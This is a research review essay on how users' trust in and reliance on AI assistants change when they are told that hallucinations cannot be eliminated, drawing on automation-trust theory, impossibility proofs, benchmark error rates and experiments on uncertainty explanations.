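# How people's trust changes when they are told that an AI system's errors cannot be eliminated

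## What the message says and what a good response to it would be

Research on trust in AI grew out of older work on autopilots, alarms and factory controllers, machines that people had to depend on without fully understanding them. Some research on AI trust examines how people's trust in a system and their use of it change when the provider tells them about the system's errors. AI chatbots and assistants sometimes produce fluent, plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. A provider can tell users that such errors are uncommon, that they are becoming fewer, or that some cannot be eliminated. Hardly anyone has studied the effect of the last message directly, and no published experiment seems to compare it with the other two. The evidence therefore has to come from experiments on related messages, research on automation, and fields such as weather forecasting and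 medicine, where professionals have long had to tell people that some uncertainty will remain.

Consider a bookkeeper who asks an AI assistant to read supplier contracts and report the payment terms. On opening the program she might see any of these notices:

- *Errors are rare: about 1 answer in 100 is wrong.*
- *Errors are becoming fewer with each version.*
- *Some errors will always remain.*

The rarity message gives a number for how often errors occur, so she can expect roughly one bad answer in a hundred contracts. She learns from the improvement message that next year's assistant should be better than this year's, but not how good this year's is. The irreducible-error message means that some errors will always remain, which is compatible with almost any error rate, whether one wrong answer in ten or one in ten million.

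All three can be true together, as when an error rate falls from 5% to 1% and then levels off at 0.5%. The errors are also permanent as a group. The makers may well be able to fix any particular mistake the bookkeeper reports, but new ones will keep turning up elsewhere. (Whether today's systems have a minimum error rate above zero is a question for mathematics and engineering, but we assume for now that they do.) Commercial chatbots commonly carry a general warning that they "can make mistakes", but readers can't tell from it how often, in which direction or for how long.

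### Trust, reliance and verification

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. Reliance is a behaviour, the act of using the output. Drawing on the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, Lee and See argue that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent people from acting on their intentions. An operator may trust a machine but leave it off because starting it takes longer than the job. The bookkeeper may distrust the assistant but use it anyway because forty contracts are due by five o'clock. A questionnaire that finds lower trust after a notice is therefore weak evidence about what people then do.

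Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the usual names for the two ways of going wrong. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. In Lee and See's example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In their example of disuse, some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse largely to false alarms, which multiply when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the hazard is. Work on AI advice uses narrower terms. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct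 advice.

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) describe two steps between the attitude and the behaviour. Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need a check, and verification is checking it against another source. They also separate attempted from successful verification, since a user can check and still miss the error. In practice, skepticism doesn't always lead to verification, because people use answers they doubt or reject them without checking. Nearly all the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed measured reliance, and far fewer measured skepticism or verification. Measuring reliance alone doesn't show why the bookkeeper accepts fewer answers after reading a notice. She may have started looking up clauses, or she may simply have lost confidence in the assistant.

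Calibration is how well trust matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability "overtrust" and trust that falls short of it "distrust". They also define resolution, which is how closely differences in trust follow differences in capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) shows why specificity matters. It tested four AI models on six kinds of financial document work. Every model extracted fixed fields from fund documents without error, but only 80% of the answers were right when the task was to reconcile a closing balance with a list of transactions. Users therefore need a different level of trust for each of these tasks.

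Lee and See also sort the information that supports trust into performance (what the system has achieved), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). The rarity and improvement messages are about performance. The irreducible-error message is closer to process, because it presents error as part of how the system works. A user who expects errors from the method may lose less trust after the next one, or may decide that the method is unsound.

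### Four possible responses

After reading that some errors will always remain, the bookkeeper could respond in four ways. She could practice selective vigilance, checking the answers most likely to be wrong, or most expensive if wrong, and continuing to use the rest. She could fall into fatalistic overtrust and stop checking because she thinks errors are unavoidable and looking for them is pointless. She could abandon the assistant, even where it does better than the alternative. Abandonment resembles what psychologists call algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgment over a better-performing algorithm. Finally, she could carry on as before.

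| Response | Checking where an error is likely or costly | Checking elsewhere | Use of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective vigilance | Rises | Steady or falls | Continues |
| Fatalistic overtrust | Falls, though a check would pay | Falls | Continues |
| Abandonment | Ends with use | Ends with use | Stops, though the alternative does worse |
| No change | Steady | Steady | Steady |

To tell these responses apart, a researcher needs outputs whose correctness is known in advance and a record of which ones each person checked. Advice experiments usually collect less than this. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) compares a person's answers before and after seeing the AI's. Someone who abandons a right answer for wrong advice has over-relied on the AI, and someone who keeps a wrong answer despite right advice has relied too much on themselves. The comparison shows nothing about reliance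 when the first answer and the advice agree, and it leaves out verification, which three of the four responses depend on. *PA-User* (2026), a simulation of people reading AI-generated content, is closer to the real choice because its simulated users accept, verify or discard each item, depending on their trust, the stakes of the subject and how much effort they have left.

To identify fatalism, the researcher also has to ask participants what they believe a check would achieve, because people can check less out of boredom or growing confidence. Fatalism is a fair description if they think errors are common and checks are useless, but not if they think errors are rare.

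### When a check is worth making

Checks cost time, so a good response cannot be to check everything. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches the error if there is one, *L* the loss if the error gets through, and *c* the cost of the check. A check is worth making when

*p × d × L > c*

Suppose that the bookkeeper's checks catch 80% of errors, that a wrong payment term costs the firm $500, and that looking up the clause costs $10 of her time. If 5% of the answers are wrong, a check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × $500 = $20 on average, so it is worth making. If 1% are wrong, it saves only $4, which is less than it costs. The break-even error rate is *c* / (*d* × *L*), where *c* is the cost of a check, *d* is the share of errors it catches, and *L* is the loss from an error. Here it is 2.5%. The size of the loss matters as much as the error rate. Even if only 1%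 of answers are wrong, a check is still worth making on a contract where a mistake would cost $5,000.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, arrive at a fuller version of the same expression. Their model worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system and check the result, or give it to the system and not check. The net value of checking with effort *s* is

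(1 − *p*ₐ) × [(*b* + *ℓ*) × *p*_w − *C*_w] × *φ*(*s*) − *C*_v(*s*)

Here *p*ₐ is the AI's chance of success, so 1 − *p*ₐ is the *p* of the simple rule. The detection chance *φ*(*s*) is *d*, and the checking cost *C*_v(*s*) is *c*. The square bracket replaces *L*. It is the sum of the benefit of success and the loss from failure, multiplied by the worker's own chance *p*_w of getting the task right the second time, minus the cost *C*_w of redoing it. Catching an error is therefore worth less when *p*_w is low.

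In this model, the worker's gain at any given level of checking is proportional to how often she delegates, so her best policy is to delegate always or never. A slight change in her skill or in the AI's accuracy can switch her abruptly from manual work to checked use, or from checked to unchecked use. Huang and colleagues vary ability and accuracy and do not study notices, but a notice that shifts a user's estimate of *p* should have a similar effect. People close to a threshold would change their use of the AI sharply and everyone else would carry on as before, so a modest average effect could hide large changes in some people and none in the rest.

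The simple rule has a precedent in factory inspection. The statistician W. Edwards Deming held that a factory should inspect every incoming part if the fraction defective exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of letting a defect through, and otherwise inspect none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) gives two of his examples. A television maker tested every circuit, at 30 cents each, to avoid $30 repairs. Only 0.015% of the circuits were defective, far below the break-even rate of 1%, and the needless tests cost nearly $18 per set. In a department store, a check cost 25 cents and a mistake cost $500 to correct later, so checking every transaction saved money when one in a thousand had a mistake. Deming assumed that inspection always finds the defect, which makes *d* equal to 1. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*,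 accepts the logic but points out that the cost of accepting a defect is hard to assess because most of it is damage to the firm's reputation. A person asking a chatbot about a symptom or a legal deadline finds *L* at least as hard to estimate.

Deming's answer is to inspect every part or none, because the parts in a bin look alike and the inspector has no reason to pick one over another. AI answers differ in subject, difficulty and consequence, so a user who can see some of those differences can be selectively vigilant by applying the rule to each answer separately.

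How much checking helps depends on what the user knows about which answers are likely to be wrong. Ahuja calculated the share of a tool's output that a reviewer would have to inspect to keep the remaining errors to 1%. When the tool stated no confidence in its answers, the share was 100%, because nothing indicated which answers to check first. When the tool had to cite its sources and state a confidence for each answer, the share fell to 49%, even though accuracy was slightly lower (94.8% against 96.2%). Real reviewers may do worse, because the study involved no people and assumed a reviewer who works strictly upwards from the least confident answer. In addition, 3 of the 20 configurations missed the 1% target. A notice that some errors will always remain gives the bookkeeper a reason to keep checking but doesn't indicate which answers to check first.

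### What permanence changes

The irreducible-error message changes how long the user should expect the present situation to last, and so the value of anything that pays off slowly, but it doesn't change the true *p* on the day she reads it. Suppose that the error rate is 5%, that each check saves her $10 after its own cost, and that she uses the assistant 100 times a year. Setting up a checking routine, which involves indexing the original clauses and getting into the habit of consulting them, costs $600. If errors persist, the routine saves her $1,000 in its first year and recovers its cost after 60 uses, or a little over seven months. If a complete fix arrives in three months, the routine saves her only $250, and she loses $350. So she has a sound reason to set up the routine if she believes errors will persist, and to put it off if she believes they are about to disappear.

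Permanent errors can still be too rare to be worth checking for. If the error rate settles at 0.1%, her $10 check is worth making only where a mistake would cost more than $12,500.

Fatalistic overtrust comes from confusing *p* with *d*. The makers cannot bring *p* down to zero, but the bookkeeper can still catch errors because she has the contract in the filing cabinet. If she wrongly concludes that her checks catch 30% of errors instead of 80%, her estimate of the expected saving from a check at a 5% error rate drops from $20 to $7.50, and skipping the check looks sensible. For some people a low *d* is accurate, because they lack the expertise or a second source. Huang and colleagues show that workers who are poor at detecting errors may rationally delegate more and check less. Less checking after a notice is therefore fatalistic only if the person also underestimates *d*.

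Before abandoning the assistant, the bookkeeper should also compare it with reading the contracts herself. At a 5% error rate, using the assistant and checking its work costs her $15 per contract: $10 for the check and $5 for the errors it misses. Suppose that reading a contract herself takes $30 of her time, and that she misreads 2% of them, which adds another $10. The assistant is then $25 cheaper per contract. The fact that its errors can't be eliminated doesn't change the comparison, because hers can't be either.

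Many readers who are told that errors are permanent will infer that they are also frequent. They may reason that no company would volunteer such a sentence if errors were one in a million. A user whose estimate of the error rate rises from 1% to 5%, past the break-even point, will start checking because of the new estimate rather than because the errors are permanent. Raising the estimate is sometimes justified, for example when a user has seen 100 correct answers in a row and concluded that the assistant no longer makes mistakes. For someone who began with no view about the error rate, Laplace's rule of succession, which Baudin applies to deliveries of parts, puts the chance that the next answer is right at 101/102, which leaves about a 1% chance of error. To separate the effect of permanence from the effect of a changed estimate, an experiment has to give every group the same error rate,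 or at least ask participants what they think it is.

### General caution and discrimination

A drop in trust is not enough to judge whether any of these notices works. Suppose a different assistant gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a user accepts 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. She accepts 14 wrong answers and rejects 8 right ones. A notice then makes her warier of every answer, and both acceptance rates fall by 20 percentage points.

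| | Before the notice | After the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 72 | 56 |
| Right answers rejected | 8 | 24 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 14 | 10 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 6 | 10 |
| Handled correctly (of 100) | 78 | 66 |

Her overreliance has fallen, and a study that counted only accepted errors would report a success. But she now rejects three times as many right answers, and she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the gap between her acceptance rates for the two is still 20 points. If the notice had lowered only her acceptance of wrong answers, from 70% to 50%, she would have avoided the same four errors, rejected no more right answers than before, and handled 82 answers correctly.

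Matching her average acceptance rate to the system's accuracy is no better as a test. If both of her original rates fell by 6 points, she would accept 80 answers in 100 from a system that is right 80 times in 100. That looks like perfect calibration, but about 13 of the answers she accepted would still be wrong. For this reason, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, had 418 people in the UK each judge 15 AI assessments of skin lesions, and compared those judgments with the AI's actual performance on the same cases. They argue that in high-stakes settings an intervention has to help people recognise when the system is reliable and when it isn't, rather than shift their average trust.

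*Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates discrimination, the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice, from response bias, a general reluctance to take advice. In its analysis, better discrimination always raises accuracy, but the best level of reluctance depends on whether the person or the AI is more accurate. A neutral stance is best when they are equally accurate. People should take more of the AI's advice when it is much more accurate than they are, and less when it is less accurate.

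General caution can still be worthwhile where mistakes are harmful enough. In the example above, the user avoids accepting 4 wrong answers but needlessly rejects 16 right ones, so she benefits overall if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times the harm of rejecting a right one. That is probably the case when someone asks about drug doses, though not when someone asks for dinner recipes.

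## Whether AI errors can in fact be eliminated

A notice can bring the bookkeeper's trust into line with the assistant's reliability only if it is true. "Our errors can't be fixed" could mean any of four things:

- Some errors will always remain, whatever the makers do.
- The error rate can't fall below its present level.
- The makers can't correct a particular error, such as a misread contract.
- Nobody can detect the errors, and the assistant can't avoid them by declining to answer.

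Several researchers have published proofs that AI systems will always make some errors, but each proof depends on assumptions that a real assistant may not meet.

### Proofs from the limits of computation

The most general proof comes from Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They treat a language model as a computable function, meaning a procedure that a computer can carry out and that always finishes with an output. They assume that each question has exactly one correct answer and that the model learns only from questions paired with correct answers. The proof then uses diagonalization, a technique that the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others:

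1. List all the models of a given kind, at every stage of their training, as the rows of an endless table.
2. List all possible questions as the columns, and fill each cell with that model's answer to that question.
3. Go down the diagonal, reading off model 1's answer to question 1, model 2's answer to question 2, and so on.
4. Define the truth so that the correct answer to each question differs from the answer on the diagonal.

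Model 1 is then wrong about question 1, model 2 is wrong about question 2, and so on, so every model in the table is wrong at least once. In a stronger version, the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models up to that number. For example, the correct answer to question 10 differs from the answers of the first ten models. Each model is then wrong about the question with its own number and every later one, so it makes infinitely many errors.

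The argument's weakness is that step 4 constructs a truth to contradict the models, and this truth need not resemble the facts about contracts or medicines. Xu and colleagues answer that their formal world is part of the real one. They point to real tasks that take too long for current models, such as listing every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet, where each extra letter doubles the length of the list. They also name two exceptions. A model that never answers never hallucinates, although one that answers any unseen question can still be wrong in some formal world. And their theorem about individual models doesn't apply to a model that draws on outside knowledge, such as a database or a search engine, as many chatbots now do.

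Other writers tend to leave out these conditions when they cite the result. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, takes it as confirming that "current and future LLMs will always exhibit some form of hallucination". *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a different impossibility proof and cautions more plainly that the impossibility "vanishes when the assumptions of the theorems do not hold".

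Even where the assumptions do hold, infinitely many errors can be too rare to matter. A model that fails on every question longer than a million words fails on infinitely many questions, but hardly anyone will ask one. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that the probability of an error can be made as close to zero as desired, given enough good training data, a suitable training method and some knowledge of how long questions tend to be. Their theorem is compatible with that of Xu and colleagues, because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. It doesn't show that any company has enough data, but it does show that the permanence of some errors doesn't rule out a lower error rate.

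### Proofs from statistics

A second argument gives a minimum error rate, but only for certain models and certain facts. It starts with pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. This produces a base model, which developers then train further to make it a useful assistant.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no rule can predict. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthdays appear there only once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing holds that the share of items seen exactly once is close to the chance that the next item will be new. About 20% of birthday statements in further text would therefore concern people whose birthdays are not in the training data. In this literature, a model is calibrated if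 its probabilities match real frequencies, so a calibrated model would also devote about 20% of its birthday statements to such people. Nearly all of those statements would be false, because the model has no information about these birthdays and only one of 365 dates is right for each person.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that receive questions and may reply "I don't know". With probability of at least 99%, the error rate is at least

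*s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures how far the model is from being calibrated. With *s* at 20%, 364 wrong dates and 100 million examples, the minimum is about 18% for a perfectly calibrated model.

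Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on other kinds of error from a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Half the statements in their test are valid and half are random errors. To score a base model on the test, we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model's probability of producing it exceeds 1/*E*, where *E* is now the number of possible errors. Suppose 10% of the false statements pass as valid. Each has a probability above 1/*E*, so together they make up more than 10% of what the model produces. But they add only 5 percentage points to its error rate on the test, because false statements are half of the test. Calibration leads to the same factor of two for valid statements misclassified as invalid. The rate at which the model produces errors is therefore at least about twice its error rate on the test. The full bound subtracts *δ* and the ratio of valid statements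 to possible errors, which is usually small.

Both papers assume training data without errors, and the errors in real data would lead models to make more. Neither paper proves that a finished assistant must err. Kalai and Vempala write that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable, since further training can reduce errors while making the model less calibrated. They find no statistical reason for errors about facts that recur in the data, such as the titles of published articles, or about facts that follow rules, such as sums. They also find no clear statistical reason for errors about a document that the user supplies, because a system could check each statement against the document and filter out the false ones. The bookkeeper's contracts fall into this last group, so the theorem about birthdays would not explain why her assistant misread a payment term.

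Particular errors can often be corrected too. Kalai and colleagues report that when DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, although the correct answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, reliably gets such questions right.

### What it costs to decline

Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Their bound does not apply to a model that declines whenever it might be wrong, because such a model is no longer calibrated in the required sense. The drawback is that it answers fewer questions.

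*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows that in parts of mathematics, a computable system that is never wrong must decline some questions that the theory settles. In a formal theory rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, no such system can say yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one. This limit doesn't apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition alone. Imamura adds that a worst-case theorem of this kind doesn't estimate how often real systems err.

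In practice, developers also have an incentive to make models guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of gaining a point and no risk of losing one. Adding a search engine doesn't remove this incentive, because a model still gains by guessing when the search finds nothing. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target in each question. With a target of 90%, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, so a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − 9(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.9.

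Better incentives would help most if models could tell which of their answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that telling them apart is the main difficulty. A model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. This ability is usually measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Published methods mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Yona and colleagues simulated a model with a score of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. To cut its error rate to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. The loss was still about 28% at a score of 0.85 and became negligible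 only from about 0.95.

Yona and colleagues recommend that models express their uncertainty instead of either answering flatly or not answering. A model would hedge when it would be likely to give a conflicting answer if asked again, and otherwise answer plainly. This keeps the useful answers and helps the bookkeeper decide which ones to check. In Ahuja's calculation, that kind of help halved the reviewer's work. A hedged payment term can still be wrong, but it would no longer count as a "hallucination", a word Yona and colleagues propose to reserve for confident errors. Some confident errors would also remain, which they call "honest mistakes", because the model is sure of a wrong answer and only more knowledge can correct it.

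### Limits of the model and chance in the world

Not knowing an obscure person's birthday is epistemic uncertainty, which someone could remove by supplying the missing fact. Forecasts also involve aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the outcome itself. For example, a bookkeeper might ask whether a supplier will deliver on time next month, which depends on the weather. If a forecaster rightly gives a 70% chance of on-time delivery, the delivery will still be late about three times in ten, and those late deliveries don't make the forecast wrong. Better data might improve the estimate, but any remaining randomness will limit every forecaster, human or machine.

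A permanent limit of this sort does not excuse false statements about the past or about a document. If a provider says that "uncertainty can never be eliminated", users can't tell whether the provider means that suppliers are unpredictable or that the assistant misreads contracts. The next section covers experiments on whether people respond differently to these two explanations. Some cases are mixed. Kalai and colleagues imagine a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. Knowing more about phones would not prevent that error, but asking the user what they meant would.

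### How far error rates have fallen

Recent test results count against the claim that AI error rates can't fall below their present level. AA-Omniscience tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Scores range from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong ones lower it, and refusals leave it unchanged. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the test, reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0, which means they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The top score on its leaderboard then rose to 33 with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and to 44 on a later version of the leaderboard with GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), launched in October 2026, even though this version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

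Errors are still common on these hard questions. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Argon made fewer errors by declining to answer. Of the questions it did not get right, it answered only 4% wrongly and declined the rest, so it was wrong on at most 4% of the whole test. But its net score was outside the top three, which suggests that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

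A single error rate for an AI assistant means little unless the provider says what people were asking. In real ChatGPT conversations with web browsing, OpenAI found at least one major incorrect claim in 22.0% of responses from o3 and 4.8% of those from its successor, gpt-5-thinking. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that two versions of GPT-5 hallucinated on 49% and 52% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

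Progress has also been uneven. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more* describes a test in which o4-mini hallucinated in 48% of its responses, three times as often as the older o1. According to Aigazine, major errors appeared in 7.3% of responses from GPT-5 Thinking, 8.8% from GPT-5.1 Thinking and 5.8% from GPT-5.2 Thinking.

The more recent reductions are large. Feedbagel's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cut factual error rates by roughly another 60% on three sets of difficult prompts, one of which covered medicine, law and finance. If the two tests are comparable, these updates together removed about four-fifths of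 such errors. OpenAI warns that it chose the prompts for their difficulty and that the results don't show how often errors occur in ordinary use.

### What a provider can truthfully say

Developers mostly tell the public about improvements. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports "significant advances in reducing hallucinations", and the company's August 2026 update reports the reductions but does not discuss whether errors will ever be eliminated. BrainAI Pro's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which summarizes an OpenAI post for general readers, states that hallucinations persist in GPT-5.

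AI developers' research papers differ in emphasis on whether errors are permanent. Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, write that "hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". Yona and colleagues, two of them at Google Research, write that eliminating hallucinations completely "faces fundamental challenges". These positions are compatible because a system can avoid false answers by declining often enough, but with present methods it would have to withhold so many good answers that few people would want to use it.

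The bookkeeper's notice, "Some errors will always remain", is therefore a reasonable forecast for an assistant that answers open-ended questions, but nobody has proved it for a finished product that can search and decline. It would be false for a narrow tool that only looks up verified answers. A provider of a general assistant could defend a longer notice:

*This assistant sometimes gives false answers that sound confident. Newer versions make fewer errors, and we can correct many of those we find, but we don't expect any version that answers open-ended questions to be free of them. Errors are more likely on little-known facts. You can catch many of them by checking the answer against a reliable source.*

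## Experiments that describe error as inherent or as missing knowledge

A few experiments have tested whether people rely on AI advice differently depending on whether its uncertainty is explained as inherent unpredictability or as missing knowledge. For example, the bookkeeper's assistant might give a wide range for what a supplier's deliveries will cost next year, either because fuel prices are unpredictable or because it has seen data on very few similar suppliers. These experiments are the closest published tests of telling people that an AI's errors cannot be eliminated, although none of them uses that message.

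### House prices

*Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people estimated house prices with an AI's help. In the first, 80 US residents recruited online each estimated the prices of 12 houses. For each house, they saw the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the living space and the median household income of the area. They estimated the price, saw the AI's price range, and could then revise their estimate.

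Half of the participants learned that the range reflected "data uncertainty" (aleatoric), and the other half that it reflected "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic). A tutorial explained where the uncertainty came from, how it could be reduced and what it meant for the advice. Only participants who answered every question about the tutorial correctly, with one retry allowed, went on to the task. Both groups received advice simulated in the same way, with stated uncertainty that ranged from 3% to 90% of the price and averaged about 45%.

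The measure of reliance was weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first guess to the AI's estimate that the person moves after seeing the advice. The midpoint of the AI's range was used as its estimate. For example, someone who first guesses $300,000, sees a range of $360,000 to $440,000 and moves to $370,000 has gone 70% of the way to the $400,000 midpoint, a weight of 0.7.

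People relied less on the advice as its uncertainty grew, whichever explanation they had read. The explanation itself made no significant difference. Holstein and colleagues estimate the gap between the groups at −0.003, but their statistical model also allows the two groups to react differently to rising uncertainty, so this is the gap when uncertainty is zero and there is nothing to explain. It is more relevant that reliance fell faster in the knowledge group, by an extra 0.17 for each unit of uncertainty (*p* = 0.08). If 90% uncertainty counts as 0.9 in the model, people whose first guess lay outside the AI's range would give the advice a weight of about 0.57 after the data explanation and 0.42 after the knowledge explanation.

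That would be a sizeable difference if it were real. But with 40 people in each group, the results are also consistent with no difference, or with one twice as large. *Balancing the Unknown* nevertheless presents the steeper fall as a finding in its conclusion, which is a stronger claim than the results support.

The two groups also had no reason to behave differently. For both groups, the researchers placed the middle of each range away from the true price by three-quarters of the stated uncertainty, so advice with 40% uncertainty was off by 30%. People who moved less towards the more uncertain advice were responding sensibly, and the explanation gave them no further information about how wrong the advice was.

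### Both explanations together

In the second experiment, another 80 people estimated the prices of 16 apartments. All of them learned about both sources of uncertainty. One group then saw only the AI's overall range. The other also saw separate ratings for data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty, each on a four-step scale from "very low" to "very high".

Showing the two ratings had little effect on average reliance. The mean weight of advice was 0.48 with the overall range alone and 0.45 with the ratings (*p* = 0.32). Among people who saw the ratings, both kinds of uncertainty reduced reliance by similar amounts. The table shows how much the weight of advice fell compared with a rating of "very low", for people whose first guess was outside the AI's range.

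| Rating | Data uncertainty | Knowledge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| High | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Very high | 0.27 | 0.24 |

None of the differences between the two columns was statistically significant. Data uncertainty had the slightly larger effect at every level, but in the first experiment knowledge uncertainty seemed to matter more. The simplest reading of the two experiments is that people responded to how much uncertainty there was and largely ignored its source.

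This time, the source of the uncertainty was useful information. The simulated advice tended to be further from the true price when knowledge uncertainty was high, so participants should have discounted the advice more heavily for knowledge uncertainty than for data uncertainty, but they did not.

When the ratings for data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty were both "very high", the average weight of advice was only 0.18 and the median was zero, so people kept their first estimate in at least half of these cases. An exploratory analysis also found that people rejected advice outright more often when they saw a high rating for data uncertainty than when they saw only the overall range. The result for knowledge uncertainty was similar but narrowly missed significance. Holstein and colleagues suggest that the ratings led people to evaluate the advice more critically. But they did not examine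 whether reliance was appropriate or decisions improved, so the extra rejections could equally reflect general caution.

Both experiments also suggest that a vague admission of error may leave people more attached to what they already believed. A first guess of $300,000 falls outside a range of $380,000 to $420,000 but inside one of $160,000 to $640,000. The person who made the guess can take the wider range as confirmation, even though it means the AI's estimate is far less certain. In the first experiment, people whose guess fell inside the range moved only about 30% of the way to its midpoint, and this hardly changed as the range widened.

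### Health insurance costs

The source of uncertainty did matter in a larger experiment. *Layers of Uncertainty* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2025) describes a two-stage study in which 240 people predicted health insurance costs with an AI's help. Trust fell when either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty was high, and aleatoric uncertainty had the stronger effect. When people were shown that uncertainty was low, they trusted the AI more than when they saw only its prediction.

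*More Than Confidence Scores* (2026), by the same three researchers, used the same task and sample size and focused on behaviour. Showing either kind of uncertainty significantly reduced reliance compared with showing no uncertainty information, and randomness in the data reduced it more than gaps in the AI's knowledge. The two papers' findings are compatible if high uncertainty discouraged people more than low uncertainty reassured them.

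We would expect this pattern if people dislike permanent limits more than fixable ones, since more examples can fill a gap in knowledge but can't remove randomness. The pattern could also arise because people think an AI with a knowledge gap can still make useful predictions about insurance, whereas any prediction of a random outcome is worthless. A larger fall in reliance doesn't show better judgment, because the quality of people's judgment depends on which predictions they stopped using.

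When people received uncertainty information, they relied on the predictions less, but their satisfaction with the system and its perceived usefulness rose modestly. Users may appreciate knowing when to ignore a prediction. A provider could therefore conclude that candour had made the assistant more or less attractive, depending on whether it measured only satisfaction or only reliance.

### Accepting error to make less of it

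A person who learns that some error is unavoidable could treat this as a reason to use a system rather than reject it. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued this in 1986 when he compared clinical judgment with statistical prediction. A clinician looks for the cause of each case and hopes to get every one right, while a statistician makes fewer errors by accepting that some predictions will fail.

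In one guessing game, a light flashes red 70% of the time and green 30% of the time, in random order, and a player has to predict each flash. Someone who always predicts red is right 70% of the time and knows that the other 30% of predictions will be wrong. Someone who hopes to do better looks for a pattern and predicts red on about 70% of the flashes and green on the rest. This player is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so trying to eliminate the errors raises the error rate from 30% to 42%.

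Einhorn saw a danger in the statistical approach too. Someone who attributes every error to chance can miss a real pattern and wrongly believe that nothing can be done. A bookkeeper who dismisses a misread contract as one of the assistant's inevitable errors may not notice that the assistant misreads every contract with a table in it.

According to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), Einhorn also proposed that people resist algorithms because they expect algorithms to err but believe humans are capable of perfection. On this view, telling people that some of an AI system's errors will always remain would confirm what they already expect of it without changing their belief about humans.

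### Choosing by the chance of a perfect answer

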